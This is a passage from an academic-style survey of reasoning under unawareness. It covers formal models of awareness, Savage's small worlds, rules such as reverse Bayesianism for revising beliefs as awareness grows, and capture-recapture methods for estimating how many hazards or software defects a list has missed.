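Heifetz, Meier and Schipper removed this limit in 2006 by using many state spaces, arranged in a lattice from poorer vocabularies to richer ones. Their main example concerns a firm worth $100 a share. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would take $20 off the value of a share, and the buyer has thought of an innovation that would add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility, and each knows that the other hasn't thought of theirs. The model has four spaces:

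- four states that settle both the lawsuit and the innovation
- two states that settle only the lawsuit
- two states that settle only the innovation
- one state that mentions neither

In every state of the richest space, the owner considers possible only the two states about the lawsuit. In both of these, the buyer considers possible only the state that mentions neither. The owner therefore thinks the buyer's picture of the firm is his own with the lawsuit removed, and the buyer makes the corresponding mistake about the owner.

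The lattice keeps all three conditions on unawareness, as well as Necessitation and Monotonicity. It drops the assumption, which Dekel and colleagues call real states, that each event is either true or false in every state. The negation of "the lawsuit happens" holds only in states whose vocabulary includes the lawsuit. This blocks the last step of the proof, because "the buyer doesn't know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is no longer true in every state, so Necessitation doesn't imply that she knows it.

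Li (2009) built a related model in which each state is a set of yes-or-no answers, and an unaware person is missing some of the questions. Halpern and Rêgo (2008) proved that the lattice can express the same facts about knowledge and awareness as Fagin and Halpern's lists if people know what they are aware of and awareness of a sentence depends only on its basic propositions.

### Unawareness of objects

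None of these models can represent an officer who suspects that she has missed something. Their languages have no words for "something" or "everything", so the question "is she aware that she is not aware of everything?" has no answer in them. Board and Chung set out to supply one, starting from the observation that people are usually unaware of things rather than facts. A legislator who has never thought of a particular loophole can't know that people will use it. But he may know that there are loopholes he hasn't thought of, and so be aware of his own unawareness, because knowing this doesn't require him to think of any particular loophole.

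The version in Board and Chung (2022), in *Object-Based Unawareness: Theory and Applications*, has five parts: a set W of states, a set O of objects, and three functions that say, for each state w,

- which objects really exist there, O_w
- which states the person considers possible, I(w)
- which objects she is aware of, A(w)

An event is now a pair (R, S), where R is the set of states in which a statement is true and S is the set of objects that the statement mentions. At state w, the person

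- is aware of (R, S) if S ⊆ A(w)
- implicitly knows (R, S) if I(w) ⊆ R
- explicitly knows (R, S) if both conditions hold.

A statement about all objects is true at w if it holds for every object in O_w. The statement doesn't mention those objects, so a person can understand it without being aware of them. Board and Chung explain the restriction to real objects with the example of a father who tells his son that horses don't have horns. The son answers that unicorns do, and the father replies that he meant real horses. In the same way, "every hazard is controlled" should not become false just because somebody can imagine a hazard that the warehouse doesn't have.

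Suppose the officer is aware of two hazards, fire and corroded drums, and has controlled both. There are two states. In the clean state, these are the only hazards. In the peroxide state, the peroxides in the ether bottles are a third hazard, which nobody has controlled. She is aware of the same two hazards in both states and can't tell the states apart.

| Statement | Clean state | Peroxide state | Can she think of it? | Does she know whether it is true? |
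|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hazard I am aware of is controlled | true | true | yes | yes |
| Every hazard is controlled | true | false | yes | no |
| Some hazard has escaped me | false | true | yes | no |
| The ether bottles contain peroxides | false | true | no | no |

Suppose the peroxide state is the actual one. The officer knows that every hazard she is aware of is controlled. Not every hazard is controlled, but she does not know whether every hazard is, and she can work out that she is unsure. An insurer who checks that each hazard on the officer's list has a safeguard confirms only that the hazards she is aware of are controlled, which she already knew.

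"Some hazard has escaped me" and "the ether bottles contain peroxides" are true in exactly the same state, but she can wonder only about the first, because the second mentions something she has never thought of. She could therefore know that she is unaware of something, but not that she is unaware of peroxides, which is how the model reconciles awareness of unawareness with the theorem's conditions.

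She is unsure whether she has missed a hazard only because the two states contain different real hazards. If both contained only fire and corroded drums, she would know that she had missed nothing, and if both also contained peroxides, she would know that she had missed something. Halpern and Rêgo's 2006 model also has words for "something" and "everything", but Board and Chung prove that a person in that model who knows what she is aware of cannot be unsure whether she is aware of everything.

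Board and Chung's structures generally violate both Necessitation and Monotonicity for explicit knowledge. "The bottles either contain peroxides or do not" is true in both states of the example, but the officer doesn't explicitly know it. Board and Chung (2021), in *Object-based unawareness: Axioms*, prove that a list of axioms exactly characterises these structures. Plausibility and AU introspection follow from the axioms. KU introspection needs the extra assumption that people hold no false beliefs. Otherwise, someone could wrongly believe that she was unaware of something she was aware of.

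The model represents unawareness only of objects, not of properties, and this limit matters for hazards. In Board and Chung's example, someone is unaware that the basketball player Yao Ming is tall, either because he has never heard of Yao Ming or because he lacks the concept of height. The warehouse officer probably resembles the person who lacks the concept. She has seen the bottles many times but has no idea that a liquid could become explosive with age. The example above avoids this problem by treating the peroxides themselves as the object. Board and Chung sketch an extension that would treat the two kinds of unawareness separately, but don't develop it.

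There is some evidence that people suspect they have missed something. In an experiment by Blume and Gneezy (2010), players could win $10 in a game with two strategies, an obvious one that won half the time and a less obvious one that always won. Some players turned down a sure $6 and then played the obvious strategy, which was worth $5 on average. Blume and Gneezy suggest that these players believed a better strategy existed but failed to find it. That seems plausible, though a player who enjoys games might do the same.

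### How the two approaches compare

Board, Chung and Schipper (2010) compare the object-based model with the lattice of state spaces in *Two models of unawareness*. In their example, one person has thought about whether a dog barks and another about whether a cat meows. These two yes-or-no questions give four states, and so 16 sets of states. An event in the object-based model combines one of these sets with one of the four possible sets of objects, which makes 64 events. The lattice also has 64 events, with 16 based in each of its four spaces. Each event in one model corresponds to an event in the other, and the correspondence preserves "not", "and", knowledge and awareness.

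They prove that a translation of this kind always exists in both directions if the lattice model may include people with mistaken beliefs. If we rule out mistaken beliefs in both kinds of model, every lattice model still translates into an object-based one, but the reverse is guaranteed only if people in the object-based model know what they are aware of.

The result is narrower than it seems, because the comparison treats every object as real in every state and so leaves out the feature that allowed the officer to wonder whether she had missed a hazard. The example still raises a similar question about what someone who has never thought of the cat should believe about "nothing meows". Board and colleagues describe three possibilities. She might think that something may meow, though she can't imagine what. She might believe that nothing meows because she can't think of anything that does,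 which amounts to applying the closed-world assumption to her own mind. Or she might be sure that something meows. Board and colleagues call this a modelling choice and find none of the three more appropriate without a specific context.

### Rights, contracts and trade

During the debate over whether the United States Constitution should include a bill of rights, James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, argued that it would be "not only useless, but dangerous, to enumerate a number of rights", because readers would conclude that the government could infringe any right not listed.

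Kim-Sau Chung and Lance Fortnow turned this argument into a game between a legislator, who writes the bill, and a judge, who interprets it 200 years later. The legislator is unsure whether there are rights he hasn't thought of. Board and Chung report that, under some conditions, in the game's only equilibrium the legislator writes no bill, even to protect the rights he knows. The more elaborate the bill, the more likely the judge is to let the government infringe an unlisted right, presumably because a long list makes an omission look deliberate. The outcome is the same even if the legislator adds a sentence declaring that all unlisted rights are equally sacred.

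Board and Chung model the legislator with two states and two candidate rights, freedom of speech and freedom to choose one's own fate. He has thought only of freedom of speech. In the actual state that is the only real right, so his list is complete. But he can't tell this state from another in which both rights are real, so his doubt about the list is reasonable.

Under a rule of insurance law called *contra proferentem*, courts read an ambiguous term against the party who drafted it. The usual defence, which goes back at least to Francis Bacon, is that the rule encourages insurers to write clearly. Board and Chung reply that customers will pay more for a more precise policy whatever rule the courts use, so insurers already have a reason to write one. They instead defend the rule by arguing that insurers have usually thought of more things than their customers.

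Board and Chung first show that ambiguity alone does not justify the rule. Suppose a policy pays out if the basement is flooded. In one state the basement is full of water, and everyone agrees that it is flooded. In another it is merely wet, and people disagree. If courts read ambiguity against the insurer, the policy pays in both states. If they read it in the insurer's favour, the policy pays only when the basement is full of water. The first rule leaves no way to write a policy that covers only the full basement, and the second leaves no way to write one that covers only the wet basement. Board and Chung prove that the two rules always allow equally many patterns of cover, so when both parties have thought of the same things, neither rule is better in every case.

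The same holds if the customer had merely forgotten something, because reading the policy reminds him. But a pet owner who reads that his policy covers balanoposthitis and tracheobronchitis may not know whether these diseases are common and expensive or rare and cheap. He knows that the insurer can tell, so he should assume that it chose whichever diseases are cheapest to cover. The customer gets no insurance in any equilibrium if, for every policy that doesn't always pay out, the insurer could substitute real diseases for which it would never have to pay. Reading ambiguity against the insurer makes this less likely, because each policy then pays out at least as often as it would under the opposite rule.

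The argument depends on what the customer believes about the things he hasn't thought of. If he thinks there are only a few unfamiliar diseases, and that each would sometimes lead to a payment, even the worst policy has some value to him. Board and Chung assume for simplicity that he knows exactly how many unfamiliar things there are, which they admit is unrealistic.

Unawareness also affects trade. In the example of the firm, the owner thinks a share is worth at most $100 because he has thought only of the lawsuit, and the buyer thinks it is worth at least $100 because she has thought only of the innovation. If each thinks the event they have in mind has some chance of happening, both are glad to trade at $100. But each believes that the other has thought of neither event and that the other therefore expects no gain or loss from the trade.

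According to a classical theorem, if people start from the same probabilities and have no false beliefs, it can't be common knowledge among them that they all expect to gain from a bet. Board and Chung ask whether this still holds when people are wrong about how much they are unaware of. Someone "living in denial" always believes there is nothing she is unaware of, and someone "living in paranoia" always believes there is something. The officer in the example would be living in denial if she considered only the clean state possible, whichever state she was actually in.

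Board and Chung prove that the theorem still holds if everyone is in denial or everyone is in paranoia, provided that people know what they are aware of and that anyone who is right about whether she has missed something is right about everything else. Under denial, a mistaken person thinks the only possible states are ones with fewer real objects than the actual state. If somebody is mistaken in one of those states, that person considers only states with even fewer objects. There are finitely many states, so the chain must end in states where nobody is mistaken, and the classical theorem applies there. The argument for paranoia is the same, except that the number of objects increases at each step. Board and Chung leave open what happens when people of both kinds deal with each other.

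### The missing probability

These models can represent a person who suspects that her list is incomplete, but they don't determine how strongly she should suspect it. Board and Chung add probabilities by assigning a number to each state, and they take those numbers as given. In the example, the officer's probability that she has missed some hazard is whatever probability we assign to the peroxide state, which could be 1% or 60%. She satisfies the conditions on unawareness in both cases, and the axioms don't cover probabilities.

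Even at 60%, she has no explicit belief about peroxides, because in this model a person can hold explicit beliefs only about objects she is aware of. She can strongly suspect that she has missed something without assigning any probability to the particular hazard. If someone tells her about the reaction, she will also need a way to revise her other beliefs, which is a problem for decision theory.

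An insurer has the same difficulty. He can write down one state in which the list of hazards is complete and another in which it isn't, but he needs evidence from outside the model to decide whether the probability that it's incomplete is 1% or 60%.

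## Decisions made on a simplified picture of the world

The insurer has to accept or refuse the warehouse even if he can't settle how likely it is that the list is incomplete, and he has to decide using a picture of the building that leaves out most of its detail. The standard account of such pictures comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). In Savage's theory, a person lists the states the world might be in, the acts open to her, and the consequence of each act in each state. She then chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its consequences weighted by the probabilities of the states.

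Leonard Savage's example is a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two states (good or rotten) and three acts, there are six consequences to compare, one of which is a five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash.

### Small worlds

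Savage described two attitudes to planning with the proverbs "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Following the first to its limit would mean choosing a single policy for the rest of one's life, with every contingency covered in detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. In practice, people confine their attention to a small world, a simplified set of states and consequences, and apply the first proverb there. He could not state general rules for choosing a small world and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

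A small world is coarser than the full one, which Savage called the grand world. If each of a dozen eggs may be good or rotten, there are 2¹², or 4,096, states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg needs only two. Her state "the brown egg is rotten" corresponds to 2,048 states of the dozen, one for each possible condition of the other eleven. Her two states ignore distinctions among the 4,096 but still cover all of them.

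The insurer might similarly use two states, "a listed hazard causes a loss" and "no listed hazard causes a loss". The second state includes the explosion of an unlisted ether bottle as well as all the years in which nothing happens. His probabilities add up to 100%, so nothing appears to be missing. But if he writes "keep the premium" as the consequence of the second state, he makes a mistake, because he records the outcome of a quiet year and leaves out the harm from the explosion.

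Savage's theory can represent that harm. He imagined a man, Jones, choosing between a sedan and a convertible. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets his holiday in a warm place and whether illness in the family leaves him short of money, though he may think of the car as a definite prize. A consequence in a small world is therefore an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own. The value of "keep the premium" should be an average over everything that can happen when no listed hazard causes a loss, but the insurer can average only over what he has thought of.

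Small worlds differ from the models of unawareness because Savage started from a person with preferences about the grand world, who could divide a coarse state again if she wanted to. An officer who has never heard of peroxides can't divide the state by whether they are present. Savage also mentioned shrinking a world by dropping states that the person regards as virtually impossible. The officer can't have done that with peroxides either, because she would have had to consider them first.

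### What leaving out a state does to a decision

Suppose that an act gains 10 in every listed state and loses 1,000 in an unlisted one, while refusing yields 0. If the unlisted state has probability p, the expected value of the act is

10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

If an act gains 10 in every listed state but loses 1,000 in an omitted state with probability p, its expected value is positive only when p is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. At 2%, the act is worth about −10. Leaving the state out sets p to zero, so the act appears to be worth 10 whatever the true risk. Dividing the listed states more finely doesn't correct this, because the act gains 10 in all of them.

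An insurer who stands to gain 10 or lose 1,000 breaks even when the odds of a hazard are 1 to 100. If his original odds on peroxides are 1 to 4, a blank on the list brings them below 1 to 100 only if the officer's detection power exceeds 0.96. At 0.9, the blank leaves a 2.4% probability of peroxides, and he would lose about 15 on average by accepting.

If he could lose only 20, the break-even probability would be 33%, and he could ignore most unlisted hazards without changing his decision. If he could lose 100,000, it would be about 0.01%. So a list that is complete enough for a decision about petty theft can be far too incomplete for one about explosions.

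### When small-world probabilities go wrong

Savage worried about a subtler problem, which can arise even when no state is missing. His theory infers a person's probabilities from her choices. If she prefers a prize awarded only if the summer is hot to the same prize awarded only if it is cool, she must think a hot summer more likely. But in a small world the prize is uncertain too, and its value may depend on the event.

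Suppose the prize is a cooling unit for the solvent store. The officer thinks that hot and cool summers are equally likely, and that the unit would be worth 30 in a hot summer and 10 in a cool one. She will strongly prefer the ticket that pays in a hot summer. Someone who treats the unit as a prize of fixed value will then infer the wrong probability. In general, if h is the better prize and g the worse, the small-world probability of an event B is

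Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P is her grand-world probability and E an expected value. For a hot summer, Q is 0.5 × 30/20, or 75%, although she believes 50%. (Savage's axioms require infinitely many states, but two are enough to show the effect.)

Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all his axioms but may give the wrong probabilities or utilities. He proved that the utilities are always right, so only the probabilities can be wrong. The small world's probabilities match the grand world's if the difference in value between prizes is the same, on average, whichever event occurs. This is plausible for a lottery, because the numbers drawn from the drum don't affect how useful a car is. But nobody can check the condition in general without knowing the values in the grand world. Savage felt that the danger of being misled was "remote", but that the lack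 of a usable test was a reason for caution. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) argues that his axioms support maximising expected utility when a person has modelled every uncertainty explicitly, but that this result does not automatically carry over to small worlds.

### Can reasoning in a small world be justified?

In 1986 the statistician Glenn Shafer argued that people construct their small worlds, with their probabilities and preferences, while they work on a problem, and that grand-world probabilities need not exist for them to discover. In his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of chance, and it is only as good as that comparison. Roulette is a poor model of a building whose hazards nobody has fully counted, because the wheel has a known number of slots.

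The philosopher James Joyce was more hopeful. In 1999 he argued that a small-world choice is reasonable if the person has good reason to think she would make the same choice after considering the problem in full detail. He also favoured formulas for expected utility that give the same answer however finely one divides the states. Such a formula keeps the insurer consistent when he divides "no listed hazard causes a loss" into quiet years and explosions, but only if the value he gave the undivided state already allowed for explosions.

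In a 2009 book, the economist Ken Binmore argued for restricting Bayesian methods to small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses Savage's proverbs to define a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, and a large world as one in which there are bridges you cannot cross before you come to them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that modern Bayesians treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances, although Savage denied that it was. In Binmore's account, people have reason to trust their probabilities in a small world because they can go through every possible surprise beforehand and adjust their beliefs until they are content with how they would respond to each, which the insurer can't do for a hazard he hasn't thought of.

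Binmore is probably right that the warehouse is a large world, but the insurer still has to decide. Joyce's condition is more useful to the insurer, who can ask how bad and how likely an unlisted hazard would have to be to change his mind. When the possible loss is 20, discovering another hazard usually won't change the conclusion of a small-world analysis, but when the loss is 1,000, a hazard with a probability of 2% is enough to change it.

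Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* treats limited awareness as normal for real people. It examines what rationality requires of them when their picture of the world is incomplete, and how their beliefs should change as they become aware of more possibilities.

### Reverse Bayesianism

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives the best-known rule for revising probabilities when a person becomes aware of new possibilities. The ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same.

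Suppose the officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the smell in bay 4 comes from drum A and a 40% chance that it comes from drum B. A colleague then mentions that it could come from gas in a blocked drain, a hazard that had never occurred to her. If she gives the drain 10%, she divides the remaining 90% between the drums in the old ratio of 3 to 2, so drum A gets 54% and drum B gets 36%. If she later rules out the drain, ordinary conditioning removes it and scales the drums back up to 60% and 40%. The rule gets its name because it does the reverse, adding states and scaling down the probabilities of the rest.

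Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on preferences. One condition is that discovering new acts or consequences doesn't change how a person ranks lotteries with known odds. Another is that it doesn't change her preferences conditional on the old set of states. In their model, a state specifies what consequence each basic act would have. Two acts and two possible consequences therefore give four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. The five new states all include the new consequence, so none overlaps with an old one.

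The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hazard should receive. If the officer gave the drain 50%, drums A and B would get 30% and 20%, and she would still be following the rule. But the decision in the break-even example depends on the new hazard's probability. Reverse Bayesianism addresses the smaller problem of how to compare the old hazards with each other after a discovery.

Even that comparison depends on how the new possibility fits with the old ones. Philosophers distinguish expansion, in which the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, from refinement, in which it divides them. Suppose the officer considers three possibilities for next year, which are a fire, a spill and a quiet year. She then learns about peroxides and assigns a 10% probability to an explosion.

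| State | Before | After expansion | After refinement of "quiet year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Spill | 15% | 13.5% | 15% |
| Quiet year | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| Ether explosion | not considered | 10% | 10% |

If "quiet year" meant that nothing at all went wrong, the explosion is a new state, and its probability comes out of the probabilities of all three existing states. If "quiet year" meant only that there was no fire or spill, it already included the explosion, as in one of Savage's small worlds, and the explosion's probability comes out of that state's alone.

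Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe the same ambiguity using a conservationist who is considering releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She hasn't realised that the moth might also eat native plants. Discovering this would refine her states if she had never considered the matter, but expand them if she had implicitly assumed that the moth would leave native plants alone. Few hazard lists record enough of the assumptions behind them for a later reader to tell which case applies.

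### Objections to keeping the old ratios

A new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair rather than just being friends. Someone then suggests that they were planning his surprise party, a possibility he hadn't considered. If he had put the odds of an affair against friendship at 4 to 1, reverse Bayesianism would keep them at 4 to 1, though the suggestion should clearly lower them.

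The same can happen when states are only divided more finely. In another of their examples, a cinema will show a foreign-language film, either a thriller or a comedy, and a customer realises that the language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the owner is simple-minded and so likely to choose an easy film, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she initially gave each genre a 50% probability. If she now thinks easy language is 80% likely, and a thriller is 70% likely given easy language and 30% likely given difficult language, her probability of a thriller rises to 62%.

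One reply in defense of the rule is that "they are having an affair" becomes a different proposition once the man has thought of the party, so the ratio between the original propositions never changed. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this would save the rule but make it nearly useless, because it could no longer be used to compare a person's beliefs before and after a discovery. Another reply is that the cinema customer is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson agree that she already had most of what she needed, but say that her reasoning lacked a step, which the distinction between easy and difficult language supplied.

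A defender could also split the change into two steps, in which awareness grows first and the old ratios change later, in response to something learned. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. Their objection is convincing for the cinema customer, who merely thinks of the possibility. It is less convincing when an outsider raises the possibility, because people rarely mention peroxides to a safety officer without a reason, so the mention is itself evidence.

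Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two cases with the same form to show that even a weaker version of the rule fails. This version keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities only when the new possibilities don't favour either of them. New possibilities meet this condition if they are incompatible with both old ones, as gas from the drain might be with a leak from either drum.

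In the first example, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. He thinks it is equally likely to be the landlord or the tenant, Bob. Then he realizes there might be a second tenant. If he gives the second tenant a 20% probability of being the singer, it seems right to give the landlord and Bob 40% each, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant from 50% to 60%.

In the second, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. An onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so he gives heads 50% and the lion 50%. Then he learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Both heads and the lion are incompatible with Stonehenge, so the modest rule keeps them equal. If he gives Stonehenge 20%, heads and the lion get 40% each, and he must believe that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing tails. He should keep heads at 50% and take Stonehenge's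 20% from the lion.

The starting probabilities are the same in both cases, but the right answers differ, so Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can rescue the rule. She attributes the difference to attitudes people already have towards possibilities they are not consciously considering. A guest on his first visit to what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to meet a second tenant, while an old friend who knows the flat well would be astonished. Their different reactions would be hard to explain if neither had any attitude to the possibility beforehand.

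Warehouse staff could differ in the same way. One officer who hears about peroxides might remark that old chemicals are always doing something nasty, while another might find it hard to believe. Their reactions would suggest different expectations about unlisted hazards, even if their lists were identical. However, Mahtani allows that her account may not cover radically new concepts, so it may not apply to an officer who had no idea that a liquid could become explosive with age.

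Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, accepts that Mahtani's cases show something is missing but doesn't conclude that reverse Bayesianism is hopeless. He separates revising the set of possibilities from extending one's beliefs to it, and argues that we need a theory of the first before we can state a rule for the second. This fits the coin example, where we mainly need to settle that Stonehenge is another kind of tails, not a third way for the coin to land. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends orthodox Bayesianism by treating awareness growth as refinement, with a catch-all for whatever a person hasn't yet described. This avoids adding entirely new states, but the catch-all still makes no predictions.

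Others have weakened the rule or asked whether it has any foundation. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the 2013 result so that a discovery can also rule out old states. If the officer's discovery about the drain also showed that drum B was empty, she could move from 60 and 40 to 90% for drum A and 10% for the drain. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* takes the standard arguments about responding to new evidence and applies them to new possibilities. Arguments that support the same rule for evidence support different rules for awareness, which suggests that rationality constrains changes in awareness much less tightly.

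*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) is about situations where one person has an interest in what another becomes aware of. A principal, such as a buyer, deals with an agent whose cost she doesn't know, and she may be unaware of some of the costs the agent could have. Since someone may raise a new possibility for strategic reasons, the paper applies reverse Bayesianism only to the costs she still can't rule out once her awareness has grown. It also adds a condition called wariness, which requires her to give at least some of the new costs a positive probability, though one in a million would be enough. In particular, if she had been unaware of the highest or lowest possible cost, she can't now treat it as impossible.

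### Expecting an outcome one cannot name

All these rules apply after a discovery, but the insurer has to decide before one. In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended their model to people who think they may discover consequences they can't yet describe. The extended model uses a person's choices to derive a probability that such a consequence will occur and a utility for it, even though the consequence may not exist.

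The officer could then add a line to her analysis for "an outcome I can't name". Suppose she gives it a probability of 3% and a value of −1,000, and gives every outcome she can name a value of 10. The act is then worth about −20, so she refuses. If she valued the unnamed outcome at −100, the act would be worth about 7. We could infer from her choices whether she dreads the unknown, but not whether 3% or −1,000 was a sensible figure.

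People can't predict what they will become aware of, since they would have to be aware of it already, yet they seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person can anticipate growth in her awareness without predicting its content. They propose a principle called Awareness Reflection, which roughly requires her present beliefs to match the average of those she expects to hold afterwards. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that an outside review will find something that would lead him to put the risk of a serious accident at 20%. Otherwise he would put it at 2%. His probability now should be 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%, although he can't name what the review would find. The calculation requires an estimate of how often reviews find something, which he would naturally base on past experience.

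### Learning from past surprises

In *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness* (2012), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin show that, under the standard logical interpretations of belief and awareness, a player in a game cannot believe that there are propositions he is unaware of. (Board and Chung's object-based model, which has a richer language, does allow this belief.) Grant and Quiggin then argue that a person of limited rationality can reach the same idea by induction from past experience. If earlier decisions turned out badly because of possibilities she hadn't considered, she has grounds to accept that "there may exist hazards I have not considered", as *Climate Change* puts it in a summary of their work.

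This seems right, and it explains how someone can have evidence about hazards in general without having evidence about any particular one. But the decision in the example depends on whether the probability is above or below 1%, and experience is rarely enough to settle that. If unlisted disasters followed 2% of similar decisions, the chance of making 50 such decisions without a disaster would be 36%. At 1%, the chance would be 61%, so a clean record of 50 hardly distinguishes a risk above the break-even point from one close to it. The insurer must also decide which past decisions count as similar, and past surprises with corroded drums may be a poor guide to the risks of ether. And since a company destroyed by a surprise makes no further decisions, the surviving companies' records may understate how often the worst surprises occur.

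In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) use the inductive argument to interpret the precautionary principle, a much-disputed guide to environmental decisions that tells people to guard against serious harm before they have firm evidence of it. They treat the principle as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, for people who may face unfavourable surprises. They assume that the decision-maker has a secure option, such as keeping to the status quo, as well as options that experience suggests may turn out worse than they look. She still analyses the decision tree she can see, but she lets the heuristic limit her choice.

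In the break-even example, refusing is the secure option. An insurer who suspects that acts of this kind have brought unlisted losses in more than 1% of cases should refuse, even if his analysis of the listed states favours accepting. He doesn't need to know what would cause the losses, only that they are likely enough and large enough. But if the true probability is 0.5%, he gives up about 5 on average each time he refuses. Unlisted outcomes can also be gains, and a rule that allows only for losses will reject some acts that are better than they look.

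Two historical cases in Steele and Stefánsson's book show how much the rule depends on which option is treated as secure. In the 1920s, Australia released a moth to control the prickly pear. The moth eradicated the cactus, so leaving things alone would have been a serious mistake, although some other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, coal was Europe's most common source of energy, and some people considered importing it a workable alternative. A planner who distrusted new technology might have chosen coal as the safer option. The decision-makers did not consider climate change, which now looks like one of the strongest reasons against coal, so the more familiar option had the hazard that was not listed.

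The same applies to the warehouse, where peroxides form in the ether bottles while they stand on the shelf. The officer might still regard leaving them there as the status quo and refuse to move them because moving them could bring surprises. Grant and Quiggin's rule works only if experience also gives reason to think the supposedly secure option is less prone to bad surprises than the alternatives. If both options may have unlisted hazards, the insurer has to compare how much the analysis of each is likely to have missed.

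## Estimating how much a list has left out

Ecologists who survey a forest can estimate how many species they missed from how often they caught the same species twice. The larger the share of repeats among new catches, the fewer species are probably left to find. Statisticians have developed formulas from this idea that the insurer can apply to hazards. The formulas all depend on repeats, so he can't use them on a single list of ten different entries. He needs a second list, or a record of many separate observations such as accident reports.

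### Comparing two lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. The proportion of marked animals in the second catch is an estimate of the proportion of the whole population that they marked. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals, and m animals are in both, the estimated population is

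N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams inspect the warehouse separately. The first lists 40 hazards, and the second lists 30, including 20 of the first team's 40. This suggests that the second team finds about half of whatever is there. Its 30 entries should then be about half of the total, so the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The combined list has 50 entries, so about 10 hazards are missing from it. The insurer can thus use the first list to estimate the second team's detection power, which he previously had to guess.

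The formula still works if one team is better than the other, but both teams must inspect the building in the same state, and somebody must match their entries correctly. If the two lists name five of the 20 shared hazards so differently that the insurer doesn't recognise them as the same, he counts only 15 matches. His estimate of the total then rises to 80, and his estimate of the number missing rises from 10 to 25.

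The teams must also work independently, and every hazard must be equally easy to find, which is the least realistic condition. Suppose the building has 100 hazards, half of them easy to find and half hard, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each list then has 50 entries, and the lists share about 34, of which 32 are easy. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Since the combined list has 66 entries, the insurer concludes that about 8 hazards are missing, when the true number is 34. The teams keep finding the same easy hazards, and the large overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. Shared blind spots have the same effect, and they also make several blank lists weaker evidence than they seem.

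The estimate can instead be too high when specialists make the lists. An electrician and a chemist look for different things, so their lists may have few entries in common, and a small overlap raises the estimate.

### Tests on documents with known errors

Software engineers borrowed the method to estimate how many mistakes reviewers had missed. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program before testing it. The insurer could similarly plant ten hazards in the warehouse. If the officer finds eight of them, along with 24 real hazards, she appears to detect 80% of hazards, and the warehouse appears to have 30 real ones. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which would make reviewers look better than they are.

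Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date the use of capture-recapture in software inspection to 1992. In an inspection, several people search the same document for defects, and each inspector's findings count as one catch. In the first application, Eick and colleagues used defects that inspectors had found separately before meeting to discuss a design. They didn't know how many defects the documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but if they had all missed the same defect, an estimate that left it out would also have seemed plausible to them.

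A better test requires documents whose defects are already known. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, used data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had inspected documents that set out what a system should do, such as the requirements for a cash machine. The eight documents, counting revised versions separately, each had between 15 and 29 known defects. The defects were real mistakes from the projects' history that the experimenters had put back. Two people checked the inspectors' notes so that a defect described in two ways counted only once.

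Six to eight inspectors had read each document, so the researchers could form many imaginary teams from them. Six inspectors, for example, make 20 different teams of three. For every team, they compared the estimated number of defects with the known number. The typical (median) errors for small teams were large, and all in the same direction:

| What the statistical model allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
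|---|---|---|
| Nothing: all defects equally easy, all inspectors equally able | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors who differ in ability | −45% | −34% |
| Defects that differ in difficulty | −52% | −28% |

Some estimators designed by the statistician Anne Chao came closer on average but were occasionally far off, and the highest estimate for any team of three was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues concluded that no method was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, they recommended a model that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Allowing for differences in inspectors' skill as well added little, perhaps because all the inspectors at Goddard were experienced.

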